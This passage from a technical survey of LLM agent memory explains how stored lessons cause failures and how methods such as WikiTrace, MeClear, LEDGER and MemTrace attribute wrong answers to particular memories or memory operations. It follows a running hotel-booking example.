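- a lesson lacks a detail it needs, such as the exact form of a command
- a lesson came from a failed run
- two lessons disagree
- an action fails.

The agent should look for the one fact that settles the question. It should never replay an old run, because that run started from a different situation. According to the instructions, a diagnosis of a failed run is a guess and often wrong.

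### How memory leads agents into failure

To see how memory causes failures, Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. The cases came from WikiTrace, a version of WikiTrace with only the lessons, and three earlier methods. An LLM judge compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first step where they diverged in a way that led to the failure, and chose a cause.

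| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 | 20% |
| The memory was valid, but not for this task | 41 | 12% |
| The agent misread or stretched a valid memory | 45 | 13% |
| The agent followed a valid memory and missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48% |

The judge traced 184 failures, or 52%, to a memory the agent had followed. It attributed a failure to a memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to the memory or the agent's actions followed its steps, so it may have missed less visible effects. The judge also worked only from the text of the runs, and nobody reran the tasks without the suspect memory to see whether the agent would then succeed.

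One of the wrong memories was a rule about lamps that an earlier method, ExpeL, had written. The agent was working in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. According to the rule, the task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was beside it or in the agent's hand. The agent turned on the lamp next to the vase and declared the task done. It failed because the task required holding the vase.

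A run that ExpeL used to write the rule shows the mistake. By turn 4 the lamp was on and the object, a pencil, lay on the desk beside it. If the rule were right, the task would have ended there, but it continued until the agent picked up the pencil at turn 8. This one run is enough to disprove the rule, but ExpeL's agent had only the rule and could not open the run.

### What happened when agents could open the sources

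The main experiment used eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft), customer service for a shop (τ³-bench Retail) and errands in everyday apps (AppWorld). Every method used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and built its memory from the same past runs. The table gives average scores over three trials.

| Task set | No memory | Lessons alone | Lessons with sources |
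|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 94.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 94.3 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 83.7 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| PlanCraft, familiar items | 72.3 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| PlanCraft, new items | 56.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| τ³-bench Retail | 86.8 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| AppWorld, normal | 75.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 72.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Average | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

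The lessons alone raised the average score by 7.5 points, and adding the sources raised it another 3.2. About half of that 3.2 comes from the two PlanCraft sets. Scores on PlanCraft's new items varied a lot between trials, with standard deviations of 10.7 points for lessons alone and 8.5 with sources, so the 8.3-point gain from adding sources on those items is uncertain. Still, the version with sources scored higher on all eight sets. With a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, it scored an average of 1.8 points higher over three sets.

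An average can rise even if memory causes failures on tasks that the agent could already do. Lee and colleagues therefore use two measures. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves once it has memory, and regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it then fails. Let B = 1 if the agent solved a task in at least two of three attempts without memory, and M = 1 if it solved the task in a given attempt with memory. Otherwise each is 0. Then:

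Gain = P(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = P(M = 0 | B = 1)

Regression, the share of tasks the agent could already do but failed with memory, was 6.5% with lessons alone and 4.5% with sources. When the agent was rerun without memory, it failed 9.7% of those tasks, because a model's behavior varies between runs. It can easily fail a fourth attempt at a task it solved in two out of three. Neither version therefore shows overall harm on this measure, even though particular memories caused some failures. Judging by the 95% confidence intervals, only the version with sources had a regression rate clearly below that of the reruns.

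Gain also improved, from 27 points above the rerun rate with lessons alone to 35 points above it with sources. Of the 172 tasks it had previously failed, the agent solved about 98 with lessons alone and about 113 with sources. Of the 649 tasks it had previously solved, it failed about 39 with lessons alone and about 26 with sources.

### Did access to the sources make the difference?

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source runs because, they say, the two versions differ only in access to them. But their published prompts for ALFWorld differ in other ways. With sources, the agent sees which run each lesson came from and whether that run succeeded. Its prompt also includes warnings that diagnoses are often wrong and that it should take from an old run only facts it can check against the present task. The agent with only lessons gets neither these labels nor the warnings.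 The warnings could make an agent more careful even if it never opens a source file.

Some evidence suggests this happened. In the three text simulations (ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and PlanCraft), WikiTrace's agent opened a source in only 22% of runs on the easiest tasks and 44% on the hardest. When it opened none, it still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than in the matching runs with lessons alone. It also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, which suggests it was choosing them more carefully.

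The lead was 1.6 to 4.7 points larger in runs where the agent opened a source than in runs where it didn't. This difference is probably a better measure of what reading a source adds, but the agent chose when to look, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would give both agents the same labels and warnings but let only one open the files.

The agents used the sources for more than checking. An LLM judge labelled 508 occasions when an agent opened a diagnosis or raw run. The most common reason, at 38%, was a routine look at how a similar run had gone. The agent revised a lesson in 24% of the runs in which it opened a source, and in another 18% it found a missing detail or a new fact. The largest lead over lessons alone, 17.3 points, came when an agent looked for a specific fact after a failed attempt. Some of the benefit thus came from having more information,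 which a longer set of lessons might also have supplied.

The failure analysis gives better evidence that agents caught bad lessons. When agents had the sources as well as the lessons, failures caused by lessons that were wrong or didn't fit the task fell from 26 to 13. Failures from misused lessons rose from 2 to 6, though these are small numbers.

Lessons from failed runs are a harder test because they depend on a guess about what went wrong. With memory built only from failed runs, access to sources reduced regression from 9.3% to 7.1% on PlanCraft, but only from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld. Checking a lesson against the diagnosis is of limited help because the same model call writes both, so they can contain the same mistake and appear consistent. The agent has to read the raw run to catch it.

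An agent can find out that it misread Dana by comparing a memory with its source, but it can't find out that the memory is stale this way. Message 1 will still support r1, "Dana's office is in Leeds", even after she moves, so the agent needs her later message to learn that r1 is out of date.

### What it costs to keep the sources

In these tests, WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than the lessons alone. It also puts every lesson into the agent's first message, and the ALFWorld memory, built from 50 past runs, had about 140 lessons. An agent with thousands of past runs would have to search for the relevant lessons and could miss the one it needed. Lee and colleagues leave that problem open.

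Raw records also take up storage and expose more private information than the memories made from them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that they may contain passwords and other credentials, confidential documents and the results of tool calls. Dana's message about her office might also mention a colleague's illness, which the assistant doesn't need to know to book a hotel. The survey recommends collecting less, restricting who can read the records, encrypting them and limiting how long they are kept.

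Deleting a record is complicated too. Infantado and Leroux note that provenance can itself be personal data, since it shows who did what and when, and that search indexes and backups can retain text after the original is deleted. Their draft allows a system to erase an entry's content and leave a tombstone, a marker that holds only the details that policy permits.

Erasing Dana's message conflicts with the hash chain described above, because each hash covers the content of its entry and the erasure would look the same as tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* suggests protecting only the structure of the log (its entries, links and order), which may be enough to reveal a missing entry without exposing what any entry contains. But the assistant can no longer use the erased message to check the inference about hotels.

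## Which memories changed a given answer?

The provenance record for Dana's hotel inference lists the 5 September booking as a later use, but the model might have chosen the same hotel without that inference. Attribution estimates how much a given memory unit changed an output.

Suppose Dana has told the assistant about her move to Bristol, but the assistant failed to update its store. On 12 September she asks for a hotel near her office, and it books one in Leeds. Four claims about r1, "Dana's office is in Leeds", are easy to confuse:

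| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The system retrieved r1 | A log of the text in the model's input |
| The answer cited r1 | The answer itself |
| The answer agreed with r1 | A comparison of the two texts |
| r1 changed the answer | Runs without r1 in which everything else stays the same |

The claim that a memory changed an answer is causal, unlike the claim that the system retrieved it. A list of memories beside an answer, such as ChatGPT's Sources display, can accurately show what the system retrieved without showing which memories changed the answer.

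### Memories that the agent retrieves, cites or agrees with

Agents ignore much of what they retrieve. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, present MemUse, a method that tracks each memory an agent receives through the rest of its run. They had a coding agent attempt 500 software tasks four times with each of four memory set-ups. Depending on the set-up, 71.5% to 98.6% of the memories in an average delivery were irrelevant to the task, and the agent left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused. In *When Does Memory Help?*, the retrieved text included the correct, current value of a fact the agent needed in 55 of the harder test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

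Citations are weak evidence too, because a model can generate an answer first and then find a source to cite for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. To detect it, the researchers inserted a model's earlier statements into random documents and gave it those documents. The model cited the altered documents in 116 of 936 cases (12%). Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test with an added control and found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training models with rewards for correct answers did not lower the rate. Both experiments used documents, but an agent could cite a memory unit in the same way.

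An agent's action can match a memory by coincidence. For example, if a memory contains advice to run the tests, most coding agents would have done so anyway. MemUse therefore counts a memory as acted on only if there is more specific evidence, such as a detail in the action that the agent could not have taken from anything else it had seen. An LLM judge looks for this evidence, and a program checks that the judge has read the relevant steps in full.

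By this standard, the agent acted on 714 memories. The judge rated 421 of them as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference, and could not decide about the other 213. These effects would not have been visible from success rates alone, because the agent solved about 73% of the tasks with each set-up and with no memory. Even in runs where a memory helped, the agent failed the task 23% of the time.

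Xu and colleagues point out that these verdicts describe a recorded run. Nobody reran the tasks without the memories, so the agent might have done as well without some of the 421 judged helpful.

### Leave-one-out removal

The direct way to test whether a memory changed an answer is to run the agent again without it. *ConMem* (2026) does this for one memory at a time, generating one answer with the memory and one without it. It withholds the earlier conversation from both runs, because if the conversation repeats a fact stored in the memory, removing the memory may not change the answer.

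When the system has retrieved several memories, the same test is called leave-one-out removal. Let M be the set of retrieved memories, and let v(S) be the average score of the agent's answers when its input includes only the memories in the set S. The leave-one-out effect of memory i is:

dᵢ = v(M) − v(M without i)

A negative effect means that the agent does better without the memory.

For Dana's request, the score can be 1 for a hotel in Bristol and 0 for a hotel in Leeds. The assistant retrieved r1 and r2, "Dana commutes to Leeds by train". With neither memory, it books Bristol, because her message about Bristol is still in the conversation. Either memory alone is enough to make it book Leeds instead.

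| Memories in the input | Booking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | Bristol | 1 |
| r1 only | Leeds | 0 |
| r2 only | Leeds | 0 |
| r1 and r2 | Leeds | 0 |

Removing r1 leaves r2 in place, and the assistant still books Leeds. The effect of r1 is therefore 0 − 0 = 0, and the effect of r2 is 0 for the same reason. Leave-one-out removal fails to identify either memory as a cause, although together they caused the mistake.

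### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, avoids this result. Imagine adding the retrieved memories to the input one at a time in a random order, and noting how much the score changes when memory i goes in. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. For n memories:

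φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of memories that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of memories in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the memories in S come before i.

Dana's case has two orders. If r1 goes in first, the score drops from 1 to 0, and adding r2 then changes nothing. If r2 goes in first, r2 causes the drop and r1 changes nothing. Each memory therefore gets:

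½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −½

The two values add up to −1, the difference between having both memories and having neither. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but leave-one-out effects don't always.

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Suppose two interchangeable harmful memories lower the score by Δ if at least one of them is present. Leave-one-out removal gives each memory 0, while the Shapley value gives each −Δ/2. With r such memories, the Shapley value of each is −Δ/r. If a store repeats one stale fact many times, each copy therefore gets only a small share of the blame, and a cut-off for "harmful" could miss them all.

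The same Shapley values can also arise when two memories cause an error only in combination. Suppose one memory records that Dana stays wherever her manager Priya stays, and another that Priya is in Leeds this week. Neither causes an error alone, but with both, the agent wrongly books Dana's stay in Leeds. Removing either one fixes the booking, so leave-one-out removal gives each memory −1, a total of −2 for a loss of 1. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same double counting for steps in an agent's run that cause a failure only jointly. The Shapley values are −½ each, as for r1 and r2.

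The repairs differ, though. Somebody has to remove both r1 and r2, but only one of the two memories about Priya. A further calculation can tell the cases apart:

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For r1 and r2 this gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and for the memories about Priya it gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. MeClear averages this quantity for diagnosis, but uses trials to choose what to remove.

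### How MeClear finds and removes harmful memories

MeClear starts after retrieval, with a fixed set of five memories in the published tests. It first screens them by leave-one-out removal. This screening is only a guide, because a memory's result may be near zero when another memory contains the same information. The system then draws 16 random orderings of the five memories, adds the memories one at a time in each ordering, and averages the change in score from each memory to estimate its Shapley value. It treats a memory as harmful if its estimate is below −0.05.

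Next, MeClear tries removing the worst memory, then the worst two, and so on down its list of harmful ones. It considers only removals that raise the score and pass a separate check that the agent now answers correctly. It picks the one with the largest gain and breaks ties by removing the fewest memories. If none qualifies, it leaves the input unchanged.

The removal applies only to the current query, and the memory store doesn't change. A memory that spoils one answer can be necessary for another. If Dana asks for help with an expense claim for her June commute, the assistant needs to know that she was working in Leeds then.

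Yang and colleagues tested the system on ten long LoCoMo conversations. They took questions that the agent reliably answered correctly and planted model-written false memories among the real ones. They kept only the false memories that demonstrably caused a wrong answer, which left 745 cases with 1,115 planted memories. In 375 cases a single memory caused the error, in 285 either of two memories was enough, and in 85 two were needed together.

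| Method | Cases in which the agent recovered (%) | Exactly the planted memories selected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MeClear | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| ContextCite | 81.5 | 43.5 |
| ProxySPEX | 77.3 | 54.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 56.8 | 34.2 |

A case counts as recovered if the agent answered correctly in two separate trials after the removal. MeClear's recovery rate was 25.5 percentage points higher than that of leave-one-out removal. It also ranked 85.9% of the planted memories at the top of its list (first if there was one, in the top two if there were two), compared with 38.3% for leave-one-out. A language model that read the memories and picked out the harmful ones did worst, with a recovery rate 38.7 points below MeClear's.

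Nearly all of MeClear's advantage over leave-one-out removal comes from the redundant cases, where MeClear recovered 68.4% and leave-one-out 6.3%. On single harmful memories, the figures were 89.6% and 87.2%. The overall gap therefore depends on the share of redundant cases in the test, which the researchers set at 38%. A real store might have more or fewer. Stores that keep old facts beside new ones, as Mem0's current design does, seem likely to have many.

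ContextCite also has this advantage, without using Shapley values. It tests random subsets of the memories and fits a simple model to the results, and its recovery rate was so close to MeClear's that the difference could be due to chance. Unlike leave-one-out removal, both methods provide evidence about how the agent behaves when several memories are missing at once.

One of the redundant cases shows how rough the estimates can be. The agent was asked which month John spent in Italy. The correct answer was December 2023, but both planted memories gave January. MeClear estimated their values at −0.094 and −0.219, although they were paraphrases of each other and did equal damage when tested separately. Both estimates were below −0.05, so MeClear removed both memories and the agent recovered. Leave-one-out removal detected no harm from either.

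The planted memories provide a known right answer, which ordinary agent runs lack. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, labelled more than 1,300 runs with help from a language model and human reviewers. Each label names exactly one primary cause, such as an instruction, a tool result or a retrieved memory. A single cause would fit Dana's booking poorly, since r1 and r2 are equally responsible.

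MeClear also has to score answers, and it does so against the correct answers in LoCoMo. A travel assistant has no correct answer to score against when Dana makes a request. It could still identify which memories changed the booking by scoring each new answer on whether it matches the original, but that would not show which booking was right.

### What the extra runs cost

Leave-one-out removal with five memories takes six runs, one with all of them and one with each memory left out. The 16 orderings in MeClear involve 80 additions, but the system saves and reuses the score of each subset, so it scores each of the 2⁵ = 32 possible subsets at most once. Each score takes at least one run of the agent and a judge's verdict. The recovery checks take two trials for each removal that MeClear tries, or up to ten more runs. Correcting one answer can therefore take about 40 runs of the agent.

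Sampling saves little computation with so few memories. On average, 16 random orderings of five memories reach about 28 of the 32 subsets, so MeClear would need only about four more scores to calculate the averages over all the orderings. Sampling saves more with larger sets. Ten memories have 1,024 subsets, and 16 orderings reach at most 146 of them. Using fewer orderings reduces computation further but also lowers accuracy. With four orderings, MeClear put only 67.6% of the planted memories at the top of its list.

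A system can also do this computation in advance. In *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate Shapley values for rules that help a model solve science and mathematics problems. They run the model on training problems with different subsets of the rules, then use the resulting values to rank the rules for new problems. The calculation is exact if they run every subset. Otherwise they give each missing subset a score of 0, the same as a wrong answer, which could distort the values. Values learned in advance also describe a rule's usual effect, which may differ from its effect on a particular answer.

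### What a retrieval log cannot show

Using records that the agent already keeps would take much less work. A retrieval log lists which memories the system retrieved for each task and whether the agent succeeded. In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) proves that under a very common arrangement such a log cannot determine the value of any memory, however long the log grows. Under that arrangement, even if tasks tend to go badly when r1 is in the input, the log cannot establish that r1 is harmful.

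The agent retrieves the same number of memories, k, for every task. A memory's value is its average effect over all the tasks. In the simplest model, where memories don't interact, the predicted success rate is the rate with no memories plus the values of the retrieved memories. Each memory's value is the same as its Shapley value.

Behnam's example has four memories and a log of six tasks, one for each possible pair. Six results look like enough to find four values. But raise every memory's value by some amount s and lower the baseline by 2s. Each task uses exactly two memories, so its prediction rises by 2s and falls by 2s, and stays the same. The two sets of values below, with made-up numbers, fit any such log equally well:

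| | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Version 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Both versions predict a 70% success rate with A and B, and 30% with C and D. In version 1, A and B help, but in version 2 no memory helps and the agent would do best with an empty store. The log shows that A's effect on the success rate is 0.1 higher than B's, so we can use it to rank these memories but not to determine whether any of them helps.

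With k memories per task, the baseline falls by ks instead of 2s. Adding more tasks with the same number of memories doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Behnam shows that the result also holds when memories interact. In the example, adding one task with a single memory and one with three would determine all four values.

If r1 and r2 are always retrieved together, because both match any question about Dana's office, the log can at best determine their combined value. If each question has its own separate set of memories and is asked only once, the log can determine at most one value in that set, even when the number of retrieved memories varies.

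Standard statistical software doesn't warn when the log leaves a memory's value undetermined. It returns a number for every memory, and for an undetermined one that number depends partly on how the software chooses among solutions that fit the log equally well. Behnam's method, LEDGER, first checks the log for this ambiguity, then reports a value and a confidence interval for each memory that the log determines and "undetermined" for the rest.

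The check needs only the lists of retrieved memories, not the answers or scores. Behnam applied it to 14 standard tests of memory and retrieval, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval, in 55 configurations that differed mainly in how many memories they retrieved. None of the configurations determined the value of any individual memory. These tests still measure whether an agent answers correctly, but their logs can't show which memories helped.

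### Varying what the agent retrieves

The remedy is to make retrieval less predictable. LEDGER uses one store for all questions and randomly chooses whether to retrieve three, five or eight memories. About 40% of these are the memories it has retrieved least often among the 20 most relevant, and the rest are the closest matches.

Behnam tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, after pooling the passages for all the questions into one store. When only the number of retrieved memories varied, the share of memories with a determined value was 0.001, because the top three memories for a question are also in its top five and top eight. With LEDGER's full rule, the share rose to 0.797. That result came from retrieving memories 24 times for each of 300 questions, and few real users ask the same question that often.

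Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on HotpotQA (95% interval 0.9 to 4.2) and rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo (1.0 to 4.4). Ordinary retrieval already found 93% of the relevant evidence on HotpotQA, so unusual choices tended to displace useful evidence. On LoCoMo it found only 24%, so there was less useful evidence to displace. The share of memories with determined values also rose less on LoCoMo, from 19% to 32% in a test on two conversations. Choosing memories more randomly determined nearly all the values on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by at least 13 points.

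A determined value can still be misleading because retrieval depends on the question. For example, a memory about train strikes might be retrieved mainly for complicated trips, which go wrong more often anyway, and the log would then make the memory look harmful. Behnam acknowledges that the values describe only an association unless the choice of memories is unrelated to such differences between questions.

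It is also not yet clear whether the values lead to better decisions. In simulated logs with known values, LEDGER's estimates were closer to the true values than a simple average of each memory's results. But when Behnam used each method to choose which 30% of the store to keep, the agent succeeded in 5.5 of 300 tasks with LEDGER's choice and 7.1 with the simple average's. LEDGER ranked undetermined memories last, and some of those may have been useful.

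### Why rerunning the agent works, and what randomness does to it

MeClear also retrieves a fixed number of memories, but Behnam's theorem doesn't apply to its reruns because the theorem concerns evidence from inputs that all contain the same number of memories. MeClear reruns the agent with none of the five memories, then with one, then with three. This measures the baseline directly and separates the effects of memories that are always retrieved together. For Dana's request, a log contains only the last row of the table, in which the assistant had both r1 and r2. Reruns provide the other three rows.

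We can estimate a memory's average effect from a log of many tasks, but r1 may have helped with 20 bookings before it ruined this one. To explain a given answer, we have to rerun the task, varying the memories behind that answer and keeping the rest of the input fixed.

A middle option between the two approaches is to randomise what the system retrieves during normal use. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) does this with known probabilities, so whether a memory appears depends partly on chance and not only on the question. This addresses the train strike problem, but it still yields averages and sometimes withholds a memory that a user needs.

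A model can also give different answers to the same input, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the missing memory mattered. Shah notes that answers from models running on a provider's servers vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them most predictable. A model on a local machine can repeat a run exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

Suppose the assistant books Leeds in 80% of runs with a particular memory and in 60% without it. Comparing one run of each would show no difference 56% of the time, and 12% of the time it would suggest that the memory made booking Leeds less likely. With ten runs of each, the typical error in the estimated difference is 20 points, as large as the difference. With 100 runs of each, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points.

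The randomness also weakens some of MeClear's results. When MeClear reuses a subset's saved score, a lucky answer counts again in every ordering that includes the subset. Shah estimates Shapley values for the steps of an agent's run and avoids reusing scores between orderings, because reuse hides the variation and gives false confidence. MeClear's mathematical guarantee covers only the choice of orderings and assumes the saved scores are fixed. The two recovery trials offer some protection, but an agent that answers correctly in 70% of runs would pass both about half the time.

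Random variation in a log tends to average out as tasks accumulate, provided the log determines the value. The four-memory example would be ambiguous even if the model always gave the same answer to the same input.

Rerunning takes too many runs to be practical for every answer. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that such methods work offline or after the fact, because a user won't wait for them. Narrowing the candidate memories first reduces the number of runs. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), a method for training agents to manage their memories, combines retrieval logs and citations with tests that delete a memory and rerun the question.

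Agents that act in the world need mock tools for these reruns, as in Shah's demonstrations, because a real tool may do something irreversible each time the agent calls it. If Dana's request were rerun with the live booking system, the agent could reserve another hotel room for each subset of her memories being tested.

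## When a memory system fails, can the faulty step be found?

Rerunning Dana's request can show that a memory about Leeds caused the wrong booking, but not how that memory came to be wrong. The assistant may have misread one of her messages, or stored the right fact and later overwritten it. To prevent the same failure for other users, a developer needs to know which step went wrong, and that step may have run many sessions earlier.

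### Mistakes that surface much later

A fact can fail to reach an answer in five ways: the system never extracts it, an update damages it, a deletion removes it, retrieval misses it, or the model receives it and still answers wrongly. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collected failures of every kind except deletions.

In one reported case, Mem0 had recorded that a user bought a tennis racket at a sports store downtown. A later update changed this to "Currently focusing on improving tennis game with a new racket". The new text is true but no longer answers the question of where the racket came from. In another case, a man named Dave mentioned two visits to car shows, and Mem0 overwrote the first visit with the second. In both cases, Mem0 recorded the original memory correctly and lost the detail in a later update.

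Suppose that Dana's assistant recorded her move to Bristol this time, and that it can overwrite old memories, as Mem0's 2025 design could. In October she mentions a workshop in Leeds. In November she asks for a hotel near her office, and the assistant books one in Leeds.

| Operation | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| o1, extract (10 September) | v1: "I've moved to the Bristol office" | v2: Dana's office is in Bristol |
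| o2, update | v2 and the old memory about Leeds | v3: stored memory, "Dana's office is in Bristol" |
| o3, extract (20 October) | v4: "I'm at the Leeds office on Thursday for a workshop" | v5: Dana is at the Leeds office on Thursday |
| o4, update | v3 and v5 | v6: stored memory, "Dana's office is in Leeds" |
| o5, retrieve (12 November) | v6 and v7: "Book me a hotel near my office" | v8: the retrieved memory |
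| o6, answer | v7 and v8 | v9: a booking in Leeds |

The mistake in o4 is easy to spot among six operations, but the logs that Deng and colleagues collected each run to more than a million tokens, and some approach ten million. In a chronological log, hundreds of operations on unrelated memories could separate o2 from o4, and o4 from o5. The order shows that o4 ran after o2, but not that o4 changed the memory o2 had written. Someone reading back from the booking would first find an answer that followed the retrieved memory and a search that returned the best match, and neither looks wrong.

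### How MemTrace defines the faulty step

MemTrace, a method from Deng and colleagues, records these connections as a graph G = (V, O, E) while the memory system runs. V is the set of variables, which are pieces of data such as messages, memories and prompts. O is the set of operations, and E is the set of edges, each linking an operation to a variable that it read or produced. Updating a memory adds a variable for the new version, as with v3 and v6, so the old version stays visible.

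Deng and colleagues look for the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation o is a candidate if it meets two conditions:

- o is faulty, and every operation upstream of it is correct
- if o had produced the correct output and everything downstream had worked perfectly, the final answer would have been correct.

If D(G) is the set of operations that meet both conditions, and tₒ is the time at which o ran, the one they want is:

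o* = arg min tₒ, over all o in D(G)

In Dana's case this is o4. Given a correct memory, a perfect search and a perfect answer would have led to Bristol.

A person or a model judges the second condition by reasoning about what would have happened, because testing it would mean replaying every later session, and a later step might still fail. Leave-one-out removal and the Shapley value, by contrast, depend on actual reruns. Because later steps can fail too, correcting o* may not correct the answer. If the assistant would have booked Leeds even with the right memory, o4 would still be the decisive fault, because the definition locates where the failure began, though other steps may also need repair.

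### Searching forward from the messages

MemTrace starts its search of the graph with a list containing the question and the eight original messages that best match a query combining the question and the correct answer. In each round, it takes the earliest variable on the list and gives a language model every operation that read or produced it. If those operations are correct, the model adds to the list the variables that carry the information onward. The search stops when the model identifies a faulty operation or after 200 rounds.

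For Dana, the query would combine her request with "Bristol". Suppose the starting list holds v1 (her message about the move) and v7 (her request for a hotel).

1. The model looks at v1. Operation o1 extracted the fact correctly, so the model adds v2.
2. It looks at v2. Operation o2 stored the fact correctly, so the model adds v3.
3. It looks at v3 and finds that o4 replaced a permanent office with a one-day visit. The other input to o4, v5, agrees with Dana's message, so o3 was correct too. The model names o4 and stops.

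The model never reaches v7, because v7 is later than everything on this path.

### How often the search succeeds

To test the method, Deng and colleagues built MemTraceBench, a set of 160 failures with the faulty operation marked in each. The failures come from four systems: one that keeps recent conversation in the context window, one that stores and searches raw passages (RAG), Mem0, and EverMemOS, which extracts memories and searches them in several stages. Three annotators from the research team labelled each case independently and settled disagreements by vote or discussion. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of the cases they both labelled, so even experts often find the faulty step hard to identify.

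The annotators also found that, of the 230 cases they labelled, the test itself was at fault in 67 and the LLM judge had wrongly rejected an answer in three. For example, one test question asked how many games John had won. The official answer was six, but the evidence supported only five.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-5.4 named the operation that the annotators had marked.

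| System | Reading the whole log | Following the graph | Searching text blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent conversation | 0.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| RAG | 52.5 | 65.8 | 87.5 |
| Mem0 | 5.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
| EverMemOS | 17.5 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| All four | 18.75 | 38.13 | 46.25 |

The first method, "reading the whole log", used only the last 600,000 tokens because the logs were too long for the model. This cut out many of the early operations, which explains part of the method's poor result.

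In the text-block method, a program turns each operation into a block of text with its name, comments, inputs and outputs, leaving out the graph's edges and the variables' identifiers. The model then searches the blocks for words or patterns, as a programming agent searches code. This method also used the fewest tokens and the least time, at about 300,000 tokens and one minute per case, compared with 1.9 million tokens and four minutes for following the graph.

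All three methods correctly named the type of error, such as retrieval or update, in 52% to 54% of cases. On EverMemOS, the graph method named the right type in 55% of cases but found the exact operation in only 7.5%.

### Are explicit links worth recording?

The most accurate method overall worked without edges, but this doesn't show that an ordinary log would be enough. The method's text blocks came from the same tracing as the graph, and each one lists what an operation read and wrote. In Dana's case, a search for "Bristol" would find o4 because its block contains both the old memory and the new one. An ordinary log might record only that an update took place.

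Another difference is that the graph shows the model only operations that involve the current variable, while text search lets it look anywhere. Nobody tested a model that could use both methods.

A poor starting point may explain much of the graph method's shortfall, because a model that follows links from the wrong message may never reach the fault. On the three systems other than the one that keeps recent conversation, the method found 44.2% of the faulty operations. It found 58.3% when given the messages known to contain the evidence and a description of the memory system. Text search averaged 59.2% on the same three systems without either kind of help.

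Where the faults lie also affects which method does better. Deng and colleagues observed that the model with text search often looked for words from the correct answer and went straight to the late operations. This works well for RAG and EverMemOS, where most faults are in retrieval or answering. The graph method did better on the systems whose faults more often begin early, though its lead on Mem0 is fewer than two of 40 cases. With a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, following the graph was more accurate overall than text search (14.2% against 9.4%), but both were poor.

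These results are stronger evidence for recording the inputs and outputs of every operation than for making a model follow the links one by one. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that dependencies narrow the search for a cause but don't prove what the cause is.

A simpler record may also be enough. *HoMe* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps memory as ordinary files and saves a version in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, after every session. If an answer is wrong, a model checks whether the retrieved text held the needed information, and then whether the final files did. If neither did, it finds the session where the information first came up and reads what each later session changed. In Dana's case, the changes from 20 October would show "Leeds" replacing "Bristol". Six rounds of redesign based on such diagnoses raised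 a system's score from 88.8% to 91.6% on LongMemEval and from 65.0% to 70.4% on BEAM. The researchers did not measure how often the diagnoses were right.

### Using the diagnoses to rewrite prompts

Deng and colleagues also tested whether finding faulty operations helps to improve a system. They used Mem0, which relies on three prompts, for extracting facts, deciding on updates and answering questions. In each of three rounds, MemTrace identified the faulty operation behind each failure on a different LoCoMo conversation, and a model rewrote only the prompts that operation used. Accuracy on seven held-out conversations rose from 59.08% to 66.70%.

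Without MemTrace's diagnoses, the same procedure lowered accuracy to 44.73%. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of diagnosis, because the model without diagnoses saw only the final answering step but also had to rewrite the prompts for two other steps. The gain of 7.62 points with diagnoses doesn't depend on that comparison, and it occurred even though the diagnoses are often wrong about individual cases. The procedure combines feedback from many failures before it changes a prompt, which may limit the harm from any one wrong diagnosis.

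### What MemTrace needs in order to work

MemTrace uses the correct answer twice, to choose the starting messages and to judge the operations. Like MeClear, it therefore relies on an answer that a travel assistant doesn't have, although Dana may supply one by complaining ("my office is in Bristol"). When the search used the correct answer, the first eight results included 70.3% of the messages that held the evidence. This fell to 59.5% with the question alone and 62.2% with the question and the system's own wrong answer. Deng and colleagues did not report how many faulty operations MemTrace finds without the correct answer.

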